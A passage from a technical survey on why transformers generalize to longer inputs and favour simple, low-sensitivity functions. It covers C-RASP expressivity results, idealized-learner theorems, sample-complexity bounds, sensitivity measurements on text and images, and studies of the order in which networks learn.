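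Periodic operations can distinguish even from odd lengths, so the second part of the proof pads the input with zeros to make them useless. Each 1 goes in its own block of 2s bits, where s is a multiple of every period in the program and exceeds the reach of its local operations. Every 1 then has the same surroundings and the same place in each period. A program for PARITY would have to distinguish an even number of blocks from an odd number, so it could be converted into a program without positional operations that determines whether a string of 1s has even or odd length. The first part of the proof shows that no such program exists.

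Hahn and Rofin's rule computes PARITY with two nested majorities, but nesting alone is not enough to express PARITY in C-RASP. The rule needs the total number of ones at every position, and a C-RASP count at position i covers only the positions up to i. If counts could cover the whole string, the rule would become a short program for PARITY. The criterion therefore gives the right answer on PARITY only because it models causal attention, yet transformers with bidirectional attention also do poorly on PARITY for long strings.

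### A guarantee for an idealized learner

Huang and colleagues prove that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs if a C-RASP program exists. For each length n, the learner does the following:

1. It observes the correct output on every input of length n/2 or less.
2. It considers all transformers with room for n positions that reproduce these outputs exactly.
3. It chooses one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

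Complexity here is a sum that includes the number of layers and heads, the number of bits per weight, the size of the weight matrices, and the squares of the attention scores that depend only on position. It does not include the network's width.

The theorem states that if the target has a C-RASP program with local and periodic operations, there is some length N₀ such that, for every n greater than N₀, the learner's choice is correct on all inputs up to length n. The proof shows that if such a program exists, the complexity of the chosen transformers stays below a fixed limit. Only finitely many algorithms fit below this limit. Each wrong algorithm makes an error at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs reach that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

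Positional encodings complicate this argument because long inputs contain distances that never occur in training. A transformer could attend between far-apart positions in a way that is undetectable on short inputs. The penalty on positional scores discourages this, and the learner considers only transformers in which the effect of positions depends on the distance between them. Together with the limits on complexity, these conditions leave only local and periodic uses of position. For transformers without positional encodings, the guarantee covers programs without positional operations.

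The theorem assumes an idealized learner rather than gradient descent. For n = 100, this learner needs the correct answers for more than 10¹⁵ bit strings. It then finds a nearly simplest transformer, but the theorem does not show how training could reach it and gives no estimate of N₀. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary initialization tends to keep the positional penalty low in wide networks, but standard training does not minimize their complexity measure. Abbe and colleagues doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because they expect large transformers with random weights to mix many computations chaotically.

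The theorem's exact condition is that a "limit transformer", a mathematical object that extends a transformer to all input lengths, can compute the target. Every suitable C-RASP program translates into a limit transformer, but Huang and colleagues leave open whether limit transformers can also compute functions that no such program can. The theorem does not show that the learner fails on PARITY.

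Limit transformers provably fail at copying and addition. If one person holds the first half of an input of length n and another holds the second half, the first person needs to send only about log n bits for the second to compute everything the limit transformer does on the second half. Copying an arbitrary string requires far more information. PARITY requires only one bit, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

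### Testing the prediction

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. The training inputs had up to 50 symbols, and the test inputs had 101 to 150. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on the 13 languages but failed on the four.

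Generalization also depended on whether the program needed positional operations. Copying distinct symbols requires a local operation, because the model must find the current symbol earlier in the input and output the one that followed it. Only transformers with positional encodings generalized on this task. When a program needed no positional operations, transformers generalized with or without positional encodings.

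These results are better evidence than the original RASP-L experiments because proofs establish which of the languages have programs. But Huang and colleagues chose training settings that worked well on inputs of length up to 100, twice the training length. The experiments therefore show that transformers generalize under some training setting, not that they will generalize after any successful training run.

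### How many examples a program requires

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) replaces complete knowledge of short inputs with a finite number of random examples. The learner, like the imagined Bayesian learner discussed earlier, draws weights at random until the network labels every example correctly. Each weight can take at most Q values.

The bound assumes that a narrow transformer, the "teacher", implements the C-RASP program exactly with these weight values. A wider and deeper network can contain the teacher if M of its weights take particular values, so a random draw succeeds with probability at least Q^(−M). With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate is then below ε if the number of examples is at least

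( M · ln Q + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε

M grows in proportion to width times depth, whereas counting all the weights would give a bound that grows with the square of the width. M grows more slowly with width because many weights connect only to parts of the network that the teacher doesn't use, so they can take any value.

The only worked example is balanced brackets, which takes 7 operations and 9 variables. For a network with 8 layers, width 512 and 256 possible values per weight, M is at least about 351,000. An error rate below 10 percent then requires about 19 million examples. The bound on the number of random draws is about 10^845,000, so no one could run this learner.

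The examples and the test strings come from the same distribution, so the result does not cover generalization to longer inputs. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report no experiments and call their bounds preliminary. The bound also gives only a sufficient number of examples, so it doesn't show that functions without a C-RASP program need more.

### Outputs that depend on a few tokens

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) gives a different condition. In its model, k tokens determine the correct output, and the rest are random and irrelevant. The relevant tokens can appear in different places in each input. One such task is to find an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and output the token that followed it.

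They prove that a simplified model of an attention head generalizes to longer inputs if k stays fixed. Their learner minimizes the average error over all inputs with lengths between L/2 and L, and they require only low average error on longer inputs. This is more realistic than requiring exact agreement on every input, but their learner is not gradient descent either.

The theorem also requires a locality condition, which Golowich and colleagues say usually does not hold in practice. They show that this condition is unnecessary with position coupling, which gives the same position number to tokens that belong together, such as a symbol and its copy in a task that reverses a string. In their experiments on synthetic tasks, generalization to longer inputs improved steadily as k fell.

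This condition helps explain why intermediate steps make PARITY easier, since each step depends on only two symbols. But MAJORITY depends on every bit and transformers still generalize on it, so generalization does not require a fixed k.

### Comparison with low sensitivity

C-RASP and average sensitivity give the same predictions for PARITY and MAJORITY, but they differ on other functions. For example, Huang and colleagues tested a language of strings over the symbols a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. A random string of any length has on average only about 1.5 positions where changing the symbol can change the answer, which suggests that the task is easy. But the language has no C-RASP program, because counting cannot pick out the most recent a or b at an unlimited distance, and transformers failed to generalize on it.

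For the parity of the first 20 bits, neither criterion reflects the difficulty, described earlier, of finding the relevant bits by gradient descent. A C-RASP program can compute this function by counting the ones among the first 20 positions and comparing the count with each odd number from 1 to 19. The function's average sensitivity is 20 at every length, so the sharpness bound of 20/n approaches zero as n grows.

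An experiment by Zhou and colleagues compares short programs with low degree as predictors of generalization. They trained a transformer on the AND of 20 bits using only 16 different strings: the string of all ones and the 15 strings with a single zero among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always one. Half of the test inputs were all ones, and the other half had a zero among the last five bits. The transformer was right on all of them.

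The min-degree interpolator ignores the last five bits because they never vary in training, so it would be right on only half of these inputs. A one-line RASP-L program searches the whole string for a zero, and would have to be longer to ignore five of the bits. Zhou and colleagues stress that this does not contradict the earlier work on the min-degree rule, which did not claim to cover every setting.

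Average sensitivity also predicts which function the transformer learns here. The AND of all 20 bits changes its output across only 20 pairs of neighbouring strings, fewer than any other Boolean function that fits the training data. The AND of the first 15 bits changes its output across 480 pairs. In the leakage experiments, however, the min-degree rule predicted the result better than average sensitivity did.

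The two criteria also address different stages of learning. Any function on strings of one fixed length has a C-RASP program, since the program can list the accepted strings. The existence of a program therefore cannot explain why PARITY is harder to learn than MAJORITY at length 30, although program length might. Sensitivity and sharpness do distinguish the two functions at a fixed length. The RASP-L conjecture applies only when training has succeeded on short inputs, but Zhou and colleagues note that transformers often cannot fit even the training data for PARITY beyond some length.

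*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that C-RASP can also be too strict, wrongly rating some retrieval tasks as hard.

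## Sensitivity and order of learning on natural images and text

A string of n bits has exactly n neighbours, each made by flipping one bit, and all inputs are equally likely. In text, a word has thousands of possible replacements, most of which turn the sentence into nonsense, and images have no smallest change that corresponds to flipping a bit. Researchers therefore had to decide which changes to the input should count before they could look for a low-sensitivity bias in real data.

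### Replacing words in a sentence

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, count only replacements that are plausible in context. Let f be a classifier with outputs between −1 and 1, and P a group of positions in the sentence x. They define

s(f, x, P) = variance of f over sentences that match x outside P

where likelier sentences count for more. For a single bit in a uniformly random string, this variance is 1 if flipping the bit changes the output and 0 otherwise, so adding it up over all the bits gives the ordinary sensitivity.

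Changing one word at a time often understates a sentence's sensitivity. In the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", a language model that fills in the third adjective from context produces only positive ones, so the variance for that position is zero, but replacing the whole phrase can make the review negative. Hahn and colleagues therefore divide the sentence into separate groups of words and add up the groups' variances. The block sensitivity is the highest total across all such divisions.

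They estimated it for 15 language tasks. The language model XLNet generated ten replacements for each group of words they tried, and in most tasks RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on the task, labelled the new sentences. The estimates are lower bounds because they could not try every group.

For simple text classification, such as separating positive from negative reviews, most inputs had a block sensitivity below 3, and it stopped rising with length after very short sentences. Three tasks that require reasoning had the highest averages:

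- RTE, which asks whether one text implies another;
- MRPC, which asks whether two sentences have the same meaning;
- WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

Simple models did worse on the more sensitive tasks. Hahn and colleagues measured how much each model reduced errors compared with always guessing the most common answer. Across tasks, the correlation between this reduction and block sensitivity was −0.71 for a classifier that averages word vectors and −0.82 for an LSTM without pretraining. For RoBERTa it was −0.05, which is not significantly different from zero.

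A bound on block sensitivity explains the result for the averaging classifier. If a model averages features that are each computed from k neighbouring words, its block sensitivity is at most 2L²C²k², where C bounds the size of the features and L bounds how steeply the output depends on the average. This limit does not grow with sentence length, because changing a group of words moves the average only in proportion to the group's share of the text.

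RoBERTa differs from the LSTM in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which difference helps. Hahn and colleagues conjecture that pretraining teaches a network generally useful high-sensitivity operations, so that it only has to learn a low-sensitivity classifier for each task.

The estimates could have reflected RoBERTa's errors on odd sentences. To check this, Hahn and colleagues had people label the altered sentences for 60 film reviews and 30 RTE items. Block sensitivity based on the human labels correlated with the original estimates (0.85 and 0.91), and RTE remained more sensitive than the reviews.

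They also trained LSTMs on random Boolean functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits with chosen levels of sensitivity. The LSTMs fitted the least sensitive functions perfectly but did hardly better than chance on the most sensitive ones after 100,000 steps. LSTMs therefore have a low-sensitivity bias too, even though they easily learn PARITY, which needs only one bit of memory.

### Adding noise to patches and word vectors

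Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, measure the sensitivity of trained networks rather than of tasks. They divide an image into patches, add random noise to one patch, and check whether the predicted class changes. For text, they add the noise to the vector that represents a word. Sensitivity is the share of patches or words for which the prediction changes, averaged over the training data.

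| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.083, ConvMixer 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.0098 | convolutional network 0.045, feed-forward networks 0.051 and 0.056 |
| ImageNet (large photographs), pretrained models | 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
| MRPC (sentence pairs) | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
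| QQP (pairs of questions) | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The transformers were less sensitive in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, all the networks reached similar training accuracy. ConvMixer, which processes images in patches but has no attention, was as sensitive as ResNet-18, so the use of patches doesn't explain the difference. The gap ranged from a factor of less than 2 on ImageNet to 75 on MRPC, and the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 differed from each other by a factor of more than 4.

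These numbers do not measure quite the same thing as sensitivity on bits. A network that separates its classes by a wide margin will change fewer predictions under noise, even if it relies on the same features as a network with a narrow margin. The noise is not always small, either. Vasudeva and colleagues normalize the word vectors, which normally gives their entries a variance of about 1, and then add noise with a variance of 15. This nearly erases the word. (A variance of 4 led to similar conclusions.)

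The two ways of measuring sensitivity also give conflicting results for MRPC. MRPC has one of the highest block sensitivities of the 15 tasks, well above QQP, but the transformer trained on it was less sensitive than the one trained on QQP. One possible reason is that a network can have low sensitivity because it has not learned the task. Hahn and colleagues found this on RTE, where an LSTM performed at chance and had the same low block sensitivity, about 0.5, on every input. Low sensitivity is therefore evidence of a simple solution only when the network is also accurate.

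Vasudeva and colleagues built an artificial dataset to separate low sensitivity from dependence on few tokens. Two rules each predicted the label perfectly. Every input contained copies of a marker that identified the label, and a larger number of tokens that each indicated one label or the other, with the majority always correct.

| Copies of the marker | Votes for and against the correct label | Sensitivity of the marker rule | Sensitivity of the voting rule | Rule the network learned |
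|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.29 | marker |
| 1 | 12 to 5 | 0.03 | 0 | voting |

Tests on inputs with the wrong marker showed which rule the network had learned. Accuracy fell to zero in the first case and stayed high in the second. The network, a single attention layer, learned the less sensitive rule both times, although in the second case that rule depends on many more tokens. However, the less sensitive rule also had the stronger signal each time. The first case set three markers against a majority of one vote, and the second set a majority of seven votes against one marker. A network that learned whichever rule had the stronger signal might have produced the same results.

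### Robustness and training for lower sensitivity

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Vasudeva and colleagues tested two transformers and two convolutional networks on 14 of these corruptions. The transformers were more accurate on almost all of them, including weather effects that do not resemble the noise used to measure sensitivity.

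This comparison cannot separate sensitivity from other differences between the architectures, so they also trained transformers to be less sensitive. One method added noisy copies of the images to the training data. The other added noise to a random patch and penalized any change in the output. Both lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on corrupted images, particularly those with noise or blur. The gains on the other corruptions were smaller but more informative, because a network trained on noisy images should cope better with noise in any case.

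The penalty also led to flatter minima. Vasudeva and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured the average change in the output, which was 39.2 after ordinary training and 9.0 with the penalty. The share of predictions that changed fell much less, from 53 to 40 percent. Part of the drop in output change may therefore come from the network producing smaller outputs overall.

### What networks learn first

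A network can learn simple functions first and still end with a complicated one. Early research on this order of learning studied ordinary feed-forward networks. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) split the functions computed by ReLU networks into waves and found that training fits the low-frequency waves first, which they called spectral bias. These waves were also less affected by random changes to the weights, much as low-sensitivity functions are in transformers. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) linked frequency to degree by proving that, when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, very wide networks more easily learn spherical harmonics (the waves on a sphere) of lower degree.

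Vasudeva and colleagues prove a weaker result for transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention, in an approximation where training behaves like a fixed linear method. Such a transformer learns products of fewer bits at least as fast as products of more bits, but the proof only compares products whose numbers of bits are both odd or both even, so it doesn't show whether the transformer learns x₂ before x₁x₂.

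Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the sensitivity of both transformers and LSTMs rose gradually as they trained on two sets of film reviews. But sensitivity can also fall during training, when a network first memorizes its training data and learns a simpler function later. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, and it began by memorizing the training pairs. Its sensitivity fell steadily from about epoch 3,000, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about epoch 9,800.

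### Simple statistics first

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that during training, image classifiers rely first on means and covariances and only later on statistics that involve more pixels at once.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by training networks on real images and evaluating them on altered ones. For example, they changed pictures of one class so that the means and covariances of the pixels matched those of another. A network that used only these statistics would assign the pictures to the second class. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, one convolutional network did so for more than 40 percent of the altered CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would give 10 percent. By the end of training, the networks no longer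 relied on these statistics alone, and the rate had often dropped below 10 percent.

For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. We can represent each position by a list of zeros with a single 1 for the token there. The product of two entries is then 1 only when both tokens occur, so its average is the frequency of the pair.

Belrose and colleagues generated random text with the same token or token-pair frequencies as the training data of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions of this text improved quickly, peaked after 64 to 256 training steps, and then got worse until about step 1,024. Later in training they improved again and surpassed the early peak, and the largest model predicted the end of a passage better than its start. It had apparently learned to identify the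 kind of text from the preceding tokens, so the later improvement doesn't mean that the models had gone back to simple statistics.

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to combinations of many tokens. The study generated text containing interactions only up to a chosen order, using a transformer whose attention weights do not depend on the input and which squares its values between layers. Each squaring doubles the number of tokens that can appear in a product. With n layers, the scores for a hidden token contain products of at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ other tokens, so interactions involve up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, including the hidden one.

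They then trained a standard four-layer transformer to fill in hidden words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tested it on the generated text during training.

| Layers in the generating model | Largest interaction | When the loss stopped improving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 tokens | after about 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 9 tokens | after about 30,000 steps |
| 6 | 33 tokens | still improving at 100,000 steps |

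A small GPT-style model that predicted the next word behaved similarly, and its loss on the low-order text levelled off within 500 steps. Rende and colleagues warn that their sampling method may leave unwanted correlations in the generated text. The deeper generators also have more parameters, so their text may be more realistic in other ways.

A controlled experiment avoids both problems. Rende and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their special transformer on artificial sequences whose only interactions were among four tokens. The loss plateaued first at the level of the best model with two-token interactions, then at the level of the best model with three-token interactions, before the network learned the full rule. The last layer changed first. If the first layer's weights start near zero, their gradients do too. Frozen bits grow slowly in the diagonal linear networks described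 earlier for the same reason.

### From the order of learning to the final function

The order of learning determines the outcome only if training stops, or no errors remain to correct, before the network learns the more complicated function. When Abbe and colleagues froze one bit of the training strings, the lower-degree function fitted every string, so no error remained to push the network towards the target. Real text contains interactions of every order, and the networks of Rende and colleagues kept learning them. Neither their study nor that of Belrose and colleagues shows a preference for simple functions at the end of training. Vasudeva and colleagues did compare trained networks, but they show only that transformers end with lower sensitivity than other architectures.

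*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites 2025 evidence from Chang and Bergen that language models develop a small subnetwork for pairs of tokens early in training. But it also raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, tend to be simple. This explanation fails on uniformly random bits, because every product of bits is +1 and −1 equally often, whatever its degree. The bit-string experiments are therefore better evidence for a bias in the networks themselves.

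According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), the training data determine whether a language model's bias toward simpler rules favours English grammar rules based on word order or on sentence structure. An earlier explanation, that transformers favour structural rules because they are simpler, doesn't account for why models learn the word-order rule first, or why different training runs end with different rules.

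### When the bias helps

A bias towards low sensitivity helps to the extent that the true task has low sensitivity, as ordinary text classification does. A random Boolean function's sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, whereas the block sensitivity of film reviews levels off. The bias is harmful for tasks such as RTE. It is also harmful for the random 10-bit functions of Hahn and Rofin, where transformers trained on part of the truth table learned functions less sensitive than the correct ones.

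If a flaw in the training data lets a single word predict the label, a rule that relies on that word may be less sensitive than the intended one. Hahn and colleagues expect such flaws to lower the measured sensitivity of a task, which would make it look easier than it is.

For images, the useful kind of simplicity appears to be local. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that varied more rapidly overall but more slowly near examples of each class.

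Weakening a simplicity bias may improve generalization. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with SAM, an optimizer that searches for flat minima. It concludes that SAM has a weaker simplicity bias in transformers, and that this contributes to its better results on new data. Simplicity bias here means learning the strongest directions of variation in the data before the weaker ones, and SAM learns them more evenly. An optimizer can therefore weaken this bias while still favouring flat minima, so the result need not conflict with the link between flatness and low sensitivity.
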